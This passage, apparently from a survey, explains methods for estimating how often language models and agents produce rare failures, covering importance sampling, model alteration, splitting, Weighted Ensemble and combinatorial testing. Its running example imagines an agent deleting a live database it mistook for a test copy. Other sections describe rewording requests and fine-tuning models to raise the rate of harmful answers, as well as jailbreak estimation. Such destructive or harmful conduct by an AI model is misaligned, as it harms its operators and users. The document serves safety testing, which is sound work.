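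They chose the settings for each model on a tenth of the requests, then used the same steered model for every request. Their estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Importance sampling also did at least as well as plain sampling for flattering the user and inventing facts, two behaviours that harmless questions can trigger. The advantage was largest where the behaviour was rare.

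The comparison is weak at the lowest probabilities because the reference values came from 10,000 plain samples. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only once on average in that many samples, and the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling had found none. Some reported estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, are far too low to check by plain sampling. The answer may really be that rare, or the steered model may have missed the original model's usual way of giving it.

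The estimates also changed greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% after one rewrite. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, but plain sampling supported the general pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each wording 100 times on a subset of 100 requests, it gave at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewrites. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in use, where people ask for the same thing in many ways. It can still be an input to a forecast across prompts like those Jones and colleagues make, as Angell and colleagues suggest.

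### Altering the model's parameters

Yang and colleagues (2026) reached much rarer events by changing the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a small set of added parameters over 300 rounds. In each round, the altered model writes 128 outputs, and training adjusts the parameters to raise a score meant to make the failure more likely. Training also penalizes the altered model at every token where its probabilities differ from the original's. The penalty grows when the effective sample size is too low and shrinks when it is high enough.

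Testers can begin training before anyone has seen the failure. If the event is the appearance of a particular word, the score is that word's log-probability averaged over all positions, which the tester can calculate even when the model chooses other words. Angell and colleagues, by contrast, need some examples of harmful answers to tune their steered models.

The researchers tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of one chosen token in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required three tokens, in a set order or in any order, or a high score from a simple profanity detector. The rarest events had probabilities near 10^-9.

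They judged accuracy by how many factors of ten separated an estimate from the true probability. The *quantile log error* is the value that 95% of repeated estimates stay within, so an error of 1 means that 95% of them are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. The more common mean squared error can make a bad method look good. When errors are measured relative to the true value, an underestimate has a squared error of at most 1, while an estimate a hundred times too high has a squared error of 9,801. A method that nearly always underestimates therefore scores well unless the test includes one of its rare, huge overestimates. Estimates from the badly altered agent in the two-step example follow this pattern.

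The table compares the number of outputs needed to reach an error of 1 on GPT-2 Small. The last column includes training the altered model. The single-token row is an average over ten events in outputs of 50 tokens, and each other row covers one event in outputs of 10 tokens.

| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Altered model, after training | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
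| One token | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three common tokens in order | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 256 | none (2.4 times slower) |

For single tokens in this range of probabilities, the average saving on GPT-2 Small was above 800-fold at all three output lengths and every accuracy level shown in the paper. In the first row, the estimated time on one graphics processor fell from about 25 days to 37 minutes. Testing Gemma-2 took about four times as many outputs from the altered model as testing GPT-2 Small for events of similar rarity and length, so the savings may shrink as models get larger.

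The savings are smaller for three tokens partly because those events are more common, so plain sampling needs fewer outputs while training takes the same amount of work. But rarity doesn't explain why the savings are smaller when the tokens can appear in any order. One ordered event with a probability of 5.75 in a million needed 1,020 times fewer outputs than plain sampling, not counting training, while the any-order event in the table, which is slightly rarer, needed only 196 times fewer. Three tokens can appear in six orders, and the altered model has to cover all of them in roughly the right proportions.

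Yang and colleagues chose these events because they could check the answers. For a single token, a tester can add up its probability at each position of ordinary outputs, whether or not the model picks it. Doing this with about a million outputs gave the probability of every token in the vocabulary at once, with a relative error of around 1% even for the rarest tokens in the study. A tester interested in one token would have little need for importance sampling. This calculation doesn't work for failures like a deleted database, and nobody has verified importance sampling on them.

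A tester who only needs one example of a failure can skip the weights and use any search that finds one. The method Gideoni and Gal (2026) present in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* had nearly twice the success rate of independent sampling at finding text patterns that pass a set of tests. It doesn't estimate how often the original model would produce such outputs, and Gideoni and Gal accept that finding sufficiently improbable ones may still take an unreasonable number of samples.

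### From one answer to 200 tool calls

If a tool responds to a given call in the same way whichever model made it, the probability of its response appears in both p and q and cancels, so the weight depends only on what the model wrote. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations with a simulated user, but they haven't tested it. For models that reason before answering, the weight also has to include the reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer.

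Output length is a much bigger obstacle. The savings from Iterative Unalignment held up reasonably well as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, but the agent in the running example might write 20,000 tokens, 400 times the longest output in the study.

An altered agent may also learn an unrealistic way to fail. Suppose the original agent deletes the database only after mistaking it for a test copy for forty calls. Training could more easily produce an agent that issues a destructive command immediately. The tester would then see many deletions, all with tiny weights, but might never see the kind the original agent commits. The penalty for departing from the original model discourages this, but it can't bring back a path to failure that the training score doesn't reward.

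Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a score that is too broad over one that is too narrow. If the failure is obtaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the score could reward any delete command. Many of the resulting runs would be harmless, which would waste money but not bias the estimate. A score that rewarded only one form of the command could miss most of the real failures. In a preliminary test with single words, a score that was too broad still gave usable estimates, though the error grew with the mismatch. It would be harder to write such a score for a mistake that has no characteristic command, such as trusting the wrong colleague.

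The possible savings are still large enough to matter. Suppose, optimistically, that the method worked as well on the agent as on the ordered three-token event, which was about equally rare. Training on 38,400 runs would cost $768,000 at $20 each, and the 1,152 runs for the estimate would add $23,000. Plain sampling would need about 3 million runs, or $60 million, for the same factor-of-ten accuracy. (The comparison leaves out the cost of updating the parameters.)

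That saving applies to one fixed prompt. In the earlier example where only one task in a thousand was dangerous, plain runs of 4,700 tasks cost $95 million. Training a separate altered agent for each of those tasks would cost about $3.7 billion. Importance sampling would save money only if one altered agent worked across many tasks. Angell and colleagues used one steered model for all 313 requests, but those were single questions, and harmful answers to them were far more common than one in a million.

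Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which developers have but outside testers often don't. A tester who can only run the agent as it is could instead copy unfinished runs that seem more likely to end in failure and continue each copy, which leaves every token's probability unchanged.

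## How much does branching from intermediate states save?

In one version of the running example, one run in a thousand obtains elevated permissions at call 100, and each of those runs then has about a one in a thousand chance of deleting the database. A tester who suspects this can search in two stages. The first is to run the agent 3,000 times up to call 100, at $10 per run. On average, three of these runs will have the permissions. The second is to make 3,000 copies in total of those three runs and continue each copy to the end, for another $30,000. Each stage has a 95% chance of succeeding, so the full $60,000 search has about a 90% chance of finding a deletion. Plain sampling would need 2.3 million full runs, or $46 million, for the same chance.

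Statisticians call branching from intermediate states *splitting*. It saves money because the tester reaches the rare intermediate state only a few times and then reuses it. But the tester must be able to save a run, including its files and accounts, and continue it more than once.

### Six stages of one in ten

Splitting can also estimate how often a failure occurs. Let p₁ be the probability that a run reaches the first stage, p₂ the probability that a run at the first stage goes on to the second, and so on up to the failure itself at stage m. A failing run passes every stage, so

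p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

The tester estimates each factor by running N continuations from the previous stage and counting the share that get through. The squared relative error of one such share is (1 − pᵢ)/(pᵢN). If the stages are independent and the errors are small, the squared errors of the factors add up:

(relative error)² ≈ (1/N) × [(1 − p₁)/p₁ + … + (1 − p_m)/p_m]

A failure that occurs once in a million runs could require six stages, each with a probability of 0.1. Each term in the brackets is then 9, and the sum is 54. A relative error of 10% requires 54/N to be 0.01, so N is 5,400, and the six stages take 32,400 continuations in all. Plain sampling needs 100 million full runs for the same error.

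If each stage covers a sixth of a run, a continuation costs $3.33 and the total is $108,000, compared with $2 billion without branching. The stages of a real failure won't be equally long, and a copy that makes no progress may have to run to the end before the tester can give up on it. But even if every continuation cost as much as a full run, the total would be $648,000.

The advantage grows quickly as failures get rarer.

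| Failure rate per run | Stages of 0.1 | Continuations per stage | Continuations in all | Full runs with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 3 | 2,700 | 8,100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 6 | 5,400 | 32,400 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 9 | 8,100 | 72,900 | 100 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 12 | 10,800 | 129,600 | 100 trillion |

The number of stages is proportional to log(1/p). Each extra stage adds error, so every stage also needs more continuations, in proportion to log(1/p). The total number of continuations therefore grows as the square of log(1/p), while the number of plain runs needed grows as 1/p.

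Having enough stages matters more than the exact probability of passing each one. For a failure rate of one in a million, twenty stages with a probability of one half each would take about 40,000 continuations, and three stages with a probability of one in a hundred each would take about 89,000. The permissions example has only two stages, each with a probability of one in a thousand, so it would take about 400,000 half-length runs. These would cost $4 million, which is still 1/500 of the cost of plain sampling.

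These budgets assume an ideal case in which every prefix at a given stage is equally likely to go on to fail, so it doesn't matter which ones the tester copies. They also assume a progress score that always recognises when a run reaches each stage. If nothing signals that the failure is getting closer, the tester can't tell which prefixes are worth copying.

### From particle shields to jailbreaks

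Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in 1951 as a way to estimate how many particles get through a thick shield. Nearly every simulated particle stops early, so the method copies those that get deep into the shield and gives each copy a smaller weight. Depth is an obvious progress score for this problem.

Engineers later developed a version for buildings and bridges called *subset simulation*, the method Zuev describes. The engineer has to define a score, such as how far a tower sways, and each stage is the set of conditions that push the score above a higher threshold. The engineer can set the thresholds from the samples as the simulation runs. If the top tenth of the samples in each round go on to the next, the probability of reaching each stage from the one before is about 0.1. *Adaptive multilevel splitting*, a closely related method, also sets its stages from the data.

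Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation to AI systems in *SCARCE*. They calculate that estimating a probability p of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples, in five rounds of 20,000, while plain sampling takes ten million. Their total grows in proportion to log(1/p) instead of its square because they keep the number of samples per round fixed. The relative error therefore grows slowly as the event gets rarer.

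Each stage in SCARCE is a set of inputs closer to failure than the last. Each round generates new samples within the set that the previous round reached, rather than continuing unfinished runs. SCARCE replaces the engineer's score with a "geometric ruler", which uses a neural network's internal representations of known failures and normal inputs to measure how close a new input is to the failures.

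To study jailbreaks, SCARCE estimated the chance of a policy violation per turn in a hypothetical population of users, a small fraction of whom were attackers. It used the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. When at least one user in a thousand was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the comparison can't confirm that the estimates were that accurate.

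The method also needs examples of the failure before it starts. A high score on the ruler isn't the same as a real violation, so the researchers multiply their estimate by a correction measured on labelled data. The correction is the share of high-scoring cases that are real violations, divided by the share of real violations that score highly. A tester who has never seen the failure can't calculate it. The researchers also prove a bound that holds whichever round the tester stops after, but it limits how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, and safety testers usually worry more about an estimate that is too low.

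### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand runs

The search in the permissions example copied three prefixes about a thousand times each. Suppose permissions aren't enough, and the agent must also have mistaken the live database for a test copy before call 100. One in ten runs with permissions has made this mistake and has a one in a hundred chance of deleting the database, while the rest have no chance. The average chance across runs with permissions is still one in a thousand, but there is a 73% chance that none of the tester's three prefixes includes the mistake. In that case, the tester could run three million continuations and none would delete the database.

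An estimate has the same weakness. If the tester copies k prefixes c times each, the variance of the observed failure share is

B/k + W/(kc)

B is the variance between prefixes in their chance of failing. W is the average variance within a prefix, which comes from randomness after the copy. Extra copies reduce only the second term, so the tester has to find more prefixes to reduce the first.

The $4 million test has about 200 prefixes with permissions, each copied about a thousand times. If all the prefixes were equally dangerous, the test's relative error would be 10%. If only one in ten is dangerous, the error is about 23%, and even unlimited copies would only reduce it to 22%, because the result depends on how many dangerous prefixes the tester happened to find, such as 15 or 25. Repeating a few tasks many times causes the same problem, as happened with METR's long tasks.

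A tester can check for this by tracing each failure back to the prefix it came from. If a thousand failures all descend from two prefixes, they provide little more evidence about how common such prefixes are than two failures would. A more reliable check is to repeat the whole procedure several times from the start and see how much the estimates vary.

### How Weighted Ensemble works

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of splitting that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. The method keeps a fixed number N of partly written outputs, called walkers. Every walker starts from the same prompt with a weight of 1/N.

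The original model extends each walker to the next checkpoint, and each walker keeps its weight. The method then sorts the walkers into bins by a progress score, which Liu and colleagues call a reaction coordinate. In their experiments, every occupied bin gets about the same number of walkers in the next round. The method draws these at random from the bin's current walkers, in proportion to their weights, and can draw one walker several times and another not at all. Each new walker gets an equal share of the bin's total weight. After the last checkpoint, the estimate is the total weight of the walkers that failed.

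Suppose there are eight agents, or walkers, each with a starting weight of 1/8. At the first checkpoint, one has elevated permissions and seven don't. These two groups are the bins, and each gets four places. The agent with elevated permissions becomes four copies with a weight of 1/32 each, and four draws from the other seven produce walkers with a weight of 7/32 each. The weights still add up to 1, but half of the remaining work now goes to runs with elevated permissions, instead of an eighth. If one of the four copies deletes the database and no other run fails, the estimated probability of failure is 1/32.

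The estimate is right on average for any bins chosen without using information from later in the run. Suppose a walker has weight w in a bin of total weight W, and the bin has n places. Each place goes to this walker with probability w/W and carries a weight of W/n, so the expected total weight of its copies is n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w. The draw therefore leaves each walker's weight unchanged on average, and the original model still generates all the text. The bins can be random or badly chosen, and the tester can change them at each checkpoint. The steps don't have to be independent.

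Keeping some runs from every bin also partly protects against a wrong guess about how failures happen. Runs without permissions stay in the test with large weights, so a deletion that doesn't need permissions can still show up. But an unbiased estimate can be far too low in nearly every test and far too high in the rest, as with the badly altered agent in the two-step example.

The bins determine how much the estimates vary. For a large number of walkers, Liu and colleagues show that

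variance of the estimate ≈ (1/N) × [U₀ + sum of (π²/α) × (U + V)]

The sum covers every bin at every intermediate checkpoint. π is the probability that an ordinary prefix falls in the bin, and α is the share of walkers the bin receives. U is again the variation within prefixes, which is how much a prefix's chance of failing changes, on average, as the model writes up to the next checkpoint. V is again the variation between prefixes, which is how much the chance of failing differs among prefixes in the same bin. U₀ is the equivalent of U for the first stretch of text.

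If every prefix in a bin has the same chance of failing, V is zero and the copying adds no noise. The score only has to group prefixes with similar chances of failing; it doesn't have to estimate those chances correctly.

Smaller bins make the prefixes in each bin more alike but leave fewer walkers per bin. When every bin gets the same number of walkers, doubling the number of bins helps only if it more than halves the sum of π² × (U + V). Splitting a bin into unequal parts that don't differ in risk makes the estimate worse. The best allocation gives each bin walkers in proportion to π × √(U + V), but the tester can't calculate this without knowing the failure probabilities. The formula also assumes fixed bins, so it is only an approximation for the experiments, which formed some bins from the data.

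### What it saved in practice

Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. They counted a story as a failure if an automatic classifier scored it as highly toxic. In their main comparison, the prompt described a girl who tries to open a strange old cabinet. About one story in 80,000 was toxic, so plain sampling with the 14,336 samples used in each test would find no toxic story about 84% of the time.

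They compared several progress scores. One applied the toxicity classifier to the unfinished story. Others grouped the early prefixes by the model's internal activations and switched to the classifier at the eighth checkpoint. They reasoned that a classifier measures how toxic a text already is, so it can't distinguish between short openings that all look harmless, while the activations may contain earlier signs of whether the story will become toxic.

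The gain in the last column is the number of plain samples that would give the same variance, divided by the number of samples used. A gain below 1 means plain sampling would have needed fewer samples.

| Progress score | Tests with no toxic story | Toxic share of final stories | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bins | 91% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity classifier throughout | 6% | 97% | 0.38 |
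| Activations at the latest token, then classifier | 9% | 54% | 1.01 |
| Activations at the latest token from two layers, then classifier | 6% | 54% | 2.02 |
| Activations averaged over all tokens, then classifier | 3% | 77% | 2.16 |

The second row shows that a method can produce many failures and still give imprecise estimates. Nearly all the final stories were toxic, yet the estimates varied more than those from plain sampling would have. This is probably because most of the toxic stories descended from a few early prefixes, so the estimate depended on which prefixes happened to survive.

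The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, doesn't reveal this because it is calculated only from the weights, so copies of one prefix count as separate evidence. Liu and colleagues report an effective sample size of 752 for the best score. With 752 independent, equally weighted failures, the estimates would have varied by about 4% from test to test, but they varied by about 155%.

Even the best gain is far smaller than perfect splitting would give. For a relative error of 10% at this failure rate, perfect splitting would need about 22,000 continuations. At the measured variance, Weighted Ensemble would need about 3.7 million samples, and plain sampling about 8 million. If the same gain held for the agent in the running example, the cost of an estimate would fall from $2 billion to about $930 million, still far above the ideal of $108,000. The saving could be larger for a rarer failure,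 or for one with clearer stages than a story turning toxic.

The gains are uncertain because a few very high estimates can dominate the variance and the number of tests was small. The paper gives 40 tests, but its percentages for tests with no toxic story fit 34. The table also shows a selection from a larger set of internal layers and switching points, so its best rows may overstate the gain from settings chosen in advance. The reference probability came from 1,048,576 plain samples, only about 13 of them toxic, so its relative error is about 28%. The average estimates of the three mixed scores were all within 5% of the reference, but the reference is too imprecise to show that they were within 5% of the true probability.

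Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on harmful requests. For three categories of request to Llama-3.1-8B, plain sampling produced harmful answers 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% of the time. With 1,024 samples per test, Weighted Ensemble with activations came closer to these rates than the rival methods did, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with plain sampling on the same budget. Putting the reported spreads into the gain formula gives gains of about 0.9, 0.6 and 5, each based on only five tests. Branching may save little when failures are this common.

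A clearer advantage is that the samples remain useful if the tester changes the definition of failure. Using a different story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about six times as common. The error of the other methods rose from below 10% to about 60%, because they had concentrated on the original event. At the lowest threshold, the Weighted Ensemble versions that used activations had errors of only about 1% to 2%. A tester who later decides to count attempted deletions as well as successful ones could reuse the same runs, although the estimate might be noisy if the bins suit the new event poorly.

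### Learned scores and regenerated endings

One of the rival methods was *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which Stephen Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024. (He is not the Zhao who analysed METR's hazards.) It also copies promising prefixes and drops others, but it uses a trained progress score, called a twist function. The twist function changes both which tokens the model is likely to write and which prefixes get copied, so the method combines importance sampling with splitting and corrects for both with weights.

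The ideal twist function would give each prefix's true chance of ending in failure, but nobody can compute this for a long output. Yang and colleagues point out that when the only signal is whether a finished output failed, learning an approximation requires examples of the failure. If the training needed a hundred deletions, collecting them by plain sampling would cost $2 billion, which is the entire budget the method was meant to reduce.

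In the cabinet test, twisted sequential Monte Carlo failed to find a toxic story 12.5% of the time, much less often than plain sampling would have. But its estimates varied so much that the gain formula gives only about 0.5. For the harmful requests with a 0.25% failure rate, it found no harmful answers in five tests, although plain sampling would find two or three per test on average.

Another approach starts from a complete output and repeatedly rewrites its ending. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed this method from chemistry, where researchers call it *transition path sampling*. The method cuts the output at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps either the new version or the old one, using a rule that favours more extreme scores. Over thousands of repetitions, the outputs drift towards rare behaviour.

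A chain biased towards extreme scores visits them more often than the original model would produce them, so Dorman and colleagues run several chains, from a mildly biased one that covers ordinary outputs to a strongly biased one that covers the rarest. Where neighbouring chains overlap, they measure how much more often the stronger one visits a given score, and use these comparisons to calculate the original model's probabilities. They tried the method on TinyStories-8M, estimating how often it writes a story that is very hard to read, or one to which it assigns a very high or very low probability.

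An ending can raise or lower either score by small amounts. Yang and colleagues later tried the method on events whose probabilities they had checked independently, and it produced no hits on those rarer than about one in 100,000. They were comparing it with their own method, but their explanation is plausible. Each new output keeps the beginning of the last one, so the chain moves in small changes and has trouble reaching a failure unlike anything it has visited. In the permissions example, a score that registers only the deletion does not favor versions in which the agent has obtained permissions but deleted nothing. A single new ending would have to include both steps, which is at least as rare as finding them in a fresh run.

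## What if nothing along the way signals that a failure is near?

Copying promising prefixes works only if the tester can tell which prefixes are promising. Suppose an agent makes six choices during a run, each with ten equally likely options, and deletes the database only if it picks one particular option at each choice. The failure rate is one in a million. If the tester can see each dangerous choice as it happens, they can rerun the first choice until the agent picks the dangerous option, which takes ten tries on average, then continue from there and do the same for each later choice. Finding the failure this way takes 60 tries on average.

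If the tester can see only whether a run ended in a deletion, a run with five dangerous choices looks the same as a run with none. Finding the failure then takes a million full runs on average. The table also shows two cases in between, assuming a full run costs $20 and each choice accounts for a sixth of that cost.

| When the tester can see that all choices so far were dangerous | Average number of tries | Average cost |
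|---|---|---|
| After every choice | 60 | $200 |
| After every second choice | 300 | $2,000 |
| After the third choice and the sixth | 2,000 | $20,000 |
| Only after the sixth | 1 million | $20 million |

A single signal at the halfway point cuts the computation needed by a factor of a thousand, but without one, copying hardly helps. Suppose the tester makes a thousand copies of every prefix after the third choice. Only one prefix in a thousand contains the three dangerous choices, and each copy of such a prefix has a one in a thousand chance of ending in a deletion, so the average chance per copy is still one in a million. The tester only avoids rerunning the first half.

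### Why the ideal signal is out of reach

The ideal progress score is a prefix's true chance of ending in failure. Yang and colleagues define it step by step, working backwards from the end. A finished run scores 1 if it failed and 0 if it didn't. The score of any shorter prefix is the average of the scores one step later, weighted by how likely the model is to take each step:

g(prefix) = sum over next steps of P(next step) × g(prefix + next step)

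The agent in the earlier example makes only two choices. The ideal score for a prefix is its chance of ending in a deletion, which is 0.01 if the agent has elevated permissions and 0.0001 if it doesn't. The agent obtains these permissions 1% of the time, so the score before the first choice is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000199. This is the failure rate the tester wanted to find, so a tester who could compute the ideal score would not need to run the test.

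Estimating the score by experiment is just as hard. In the six-choice example, the prefix with the dangerous first choice scores one in 100,000, so it takes 100,000 continuations on average to see one failure from it. The other nine prefixes score zero. Since the tester doesn't know which prefix is dangerous, all ten need about 100,000 continuations, or a million in total. The tester would use as many runs as plain sampling needs to find a failure, and would learn only the first of the six choices.

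Training a model on old logs to predict the score runs into the same shortage of failures. Yang and colleagues add that the model would have to give sensible scores to unfinished runs and to runs that ended well. A single failing log wouldn't show which of its 200 calls mattered.

The tester can instead use the kind of broad score recommended for importance sampling, one that rewards a run for doing something every failure requires, such as issuing a delete command. This amounts to adding one visible stage to the table above. It works if the tester knows of such a requirement and can tell that a run has met it before the run ends.

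### How well does early confidence predict failure?

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's own confidence can serve as a warning sign. It studied research agents, which search the web and read pages to answer difficult questions. Five models attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and reported their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The paper also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave their own tokens.

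Each measure's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as less promising than a randomly chosen successful one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure averaged more than 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Combining the measures didn't beat stated confidence alone, and the best way of combining stated confidence over time raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62.

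The proposed explanation is that research agents often abandon one line of search for another, and their confidence in an abandoned line is a weak guide to whether the final answer will be correct. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 by five steps after the switch. However, steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, so this comparison can't show that switching caused the rise.

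Early confidence was more informative in a test of command-line work, where the three models tested had halfway values between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so an agent can't abandon an earlier step as easily as a web search. If they are right, this would help people who test software agents, whose early mistakes also tend to persist.

To estimate how much these values might help with splitting, suppose failures are rare and the scores of failing and successful runs follow two bell curves of equal width. A tester who copies only the tenth of runs scored most likely to fail at the halfway point would keep about 18% of the runs heading for failure if the AUROC were 0.60, and about 43% if it were 0.78. Choosing a tenth at random would keep 10%, and a score that perfectly separated the two groups would keep all of them.

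These values may not carry over to harmful acts. In the study, failure meant a wrong answer or an unfinished task, and the research agents failed in about 62% of runs. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy may delete it with full confidence. Other signals might work better than confidence, and the paper reports preliminary support for using a separate monitor.

### Assuming that only a few events matter

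Without a warning signal, a tester can still make progress by assuming that only a few events need to combine to cause a failure, whatever else happens in the run. Programmers use this assumption to find bugs in programs that run several *threads* (sequences of steps) at once. The computer switches between threads in an order that varies from run to run. With n threads and k steps in total, there are roughly n^k possible orders. If a bug appeared in only one of them, no method of choosing orders at random could guarantee more than about a 1/n^k chance of finding it per run.

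Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) argue in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* that real bugs depend on far fewer ordering constraints. They define a bug's *depth* as the smallest number of these constraints needed to trigger it. If a program crashes because one thread uses a file before another has created it, the depth is 1. If one thread checks that a file exists, another deletes it, and the first then tries to open it, the depth is 2, because the deletion must come after the check and before the opening.

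Their method, *probabilistic concurrency testing*, controls the order of the steps. It gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. To look for bugs of depth d, it also picks d − 1 steps at random before the run starts. When the run reaches one of these steps, the current thread drops to a priority below all the starting ones. Each run then finds any given bug of depth d with probability at least

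1/(n × k^(d−1))

The factor 1/n is the chance that the lowest starting priority goes to the thread that must be held back for the bug to occur. Each factor of 1/k is the chance that a priority change falls on the exact step required to trigger the bug. The remaining steps don't reduce the probability because the bug doesn't depend on them.

Picking a thread at random before every step would be much less effective. Suppose a bug appears only if one of two threads takes 50 steps before the other takes its first. A coin toss at each step would have to pick that thread 50 times in a row. With random priorities, the right thread goes first in half of all runs.

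Suppose two software agents share a code base and make 200 tool calls between them, and the tester decides which agent goes next. There are about 1.6 × 10^60 possible orders. At $20 per run, the guarantee gives the following budgets.

| Depth of the bug | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of finding it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 | $100 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1,200 | $24,000 |
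| 3 | 1 in 80,000 | 240,000 | $4.8 million |
| 4 | 1 in 16 million | 48 million | $960 million |

The method finds shallow bugs in few runs but is useless for deep ones, and the tester doesn't know a bug's depth in advance. Still, if 1,200 runs produce no failure, the tester knows that any particular bug of depth 2 would have had at least a 95% chance of showing up.

The method often does much better than its guarantee, which covers the worst case. Burckhardt and colleagues tried it on part of a Microsoft system called Dryad, with five threads, 9,631 relevant steps and a known bug of depth 2. The guaranteed chance of finding the bug was about one in 48,000 per run, but the method found it in 16% of runs. A million runs of ordinary testing under heavy load did not find it. The chance is higher than the guarantee if the bug can arise in several ways, or if the change of priority can fall anywhere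 within a range of steps.

AI agents would weaken the guarantee because their choices also vary from run to run. If the bug can occur with only a tenth of the choices the agents might make, the guaranteed chance of finding it is a tenth as large. The method also can't estimate how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, where nobody sets the priorities. Someone testing a single agent has no second thread to reorder, but can vary the conditions the agent works under.

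### Covering every small combination

Suppose a tester suspects that some combination of a full disk, elevated permissions and an expired login leads to a deletion. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. If only two conditions are needed to cause the deletion, four tests are enough.

| Test | Disk full | Elevated permissions | Login expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
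| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. A table with this property is a *covering array*, and the saving in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten two-valued conditions have 1,024 combinations, but *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three conditions. So few tests are enough because each one sets all ten conditions and so covers one combination for each of the 120 groups of three.

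In general, the number of tests grows as v^t × log n, where n is the number of conditions, v is the number of values each can take and t is the number that must combine. Adding conditions therefore requires few extra tests, but covering larger combinations requires many more. Ten conditions with four values each have about a million combinations, but 151 tests are enough to cover every combination of values for any three conditions. Choosing values at random would take more than 900 tests to do the same.

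Suppose the agent in the running example deletes the database whenever three of the ten conditions are present together, and each of those three occurs independently in one run in a hundred. The failure rate in ordinary use is then one in a million. The 13 tests would find the failure for $260, while plain sampling would cost $60 million. However, an agent may not fail every time the conditions are present. If each of the three occurred in about one run in 22, and together they led to a deletion only 1% of the time, the overall rate would still be about one in a million and plain sampling would still cost $60 million. The tester would then have to repeat each of the 13 tests about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, at a cost of $78,000.

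Instead of a progress score, the tester needs a list of conditions that includes the right ones, and a way to create them. An administrator can fill a disk or grant permissions before a run starts, but it is harder to make an agent mistake one database for another. A covering array also can't help with the six-choice failure at the start of this section. That failure depends on all six choices together, and each has ten options, so the array would have to include all million combinations.

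### How many conditions do software failures need?

The case for covering arrays rests on records of past failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares several collections of these records. Of 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, all but three involved faults that testing every pair of conditions could have detected, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. In 329 error reports from a NASA data system, a single condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, up to two conditions accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%.

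*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST, reports that all or nearly all software failures involve one to six factors, but that testing every combination of up to six factors doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

The records are biased because they contain only failures that someone noticed and explained. A failure that needs eight unusual conditions may not have happened yet. If testing removes the simple faults first, failures in released products should need more conditions than failures in systems under development. Kuhn and colleagues looked for this pattern and didn't clearly find it, which is somewhat reassuring. But the 233 device recalls they couldn't analyse might have been more complicated than the 109 they could.

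They also warn that the approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, as most agents' behaviour does. A standard covering array ensures that some test combines a full disk with elevated permissions, but not that the disk fills up first.

Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, address this with sets of tests that cover every order of any few events. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests are enough to include any three of them in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. Covering any four takes 72 tests. If only the order of two events matters, two tests are enough for any number of events, because the second can reverse the first.

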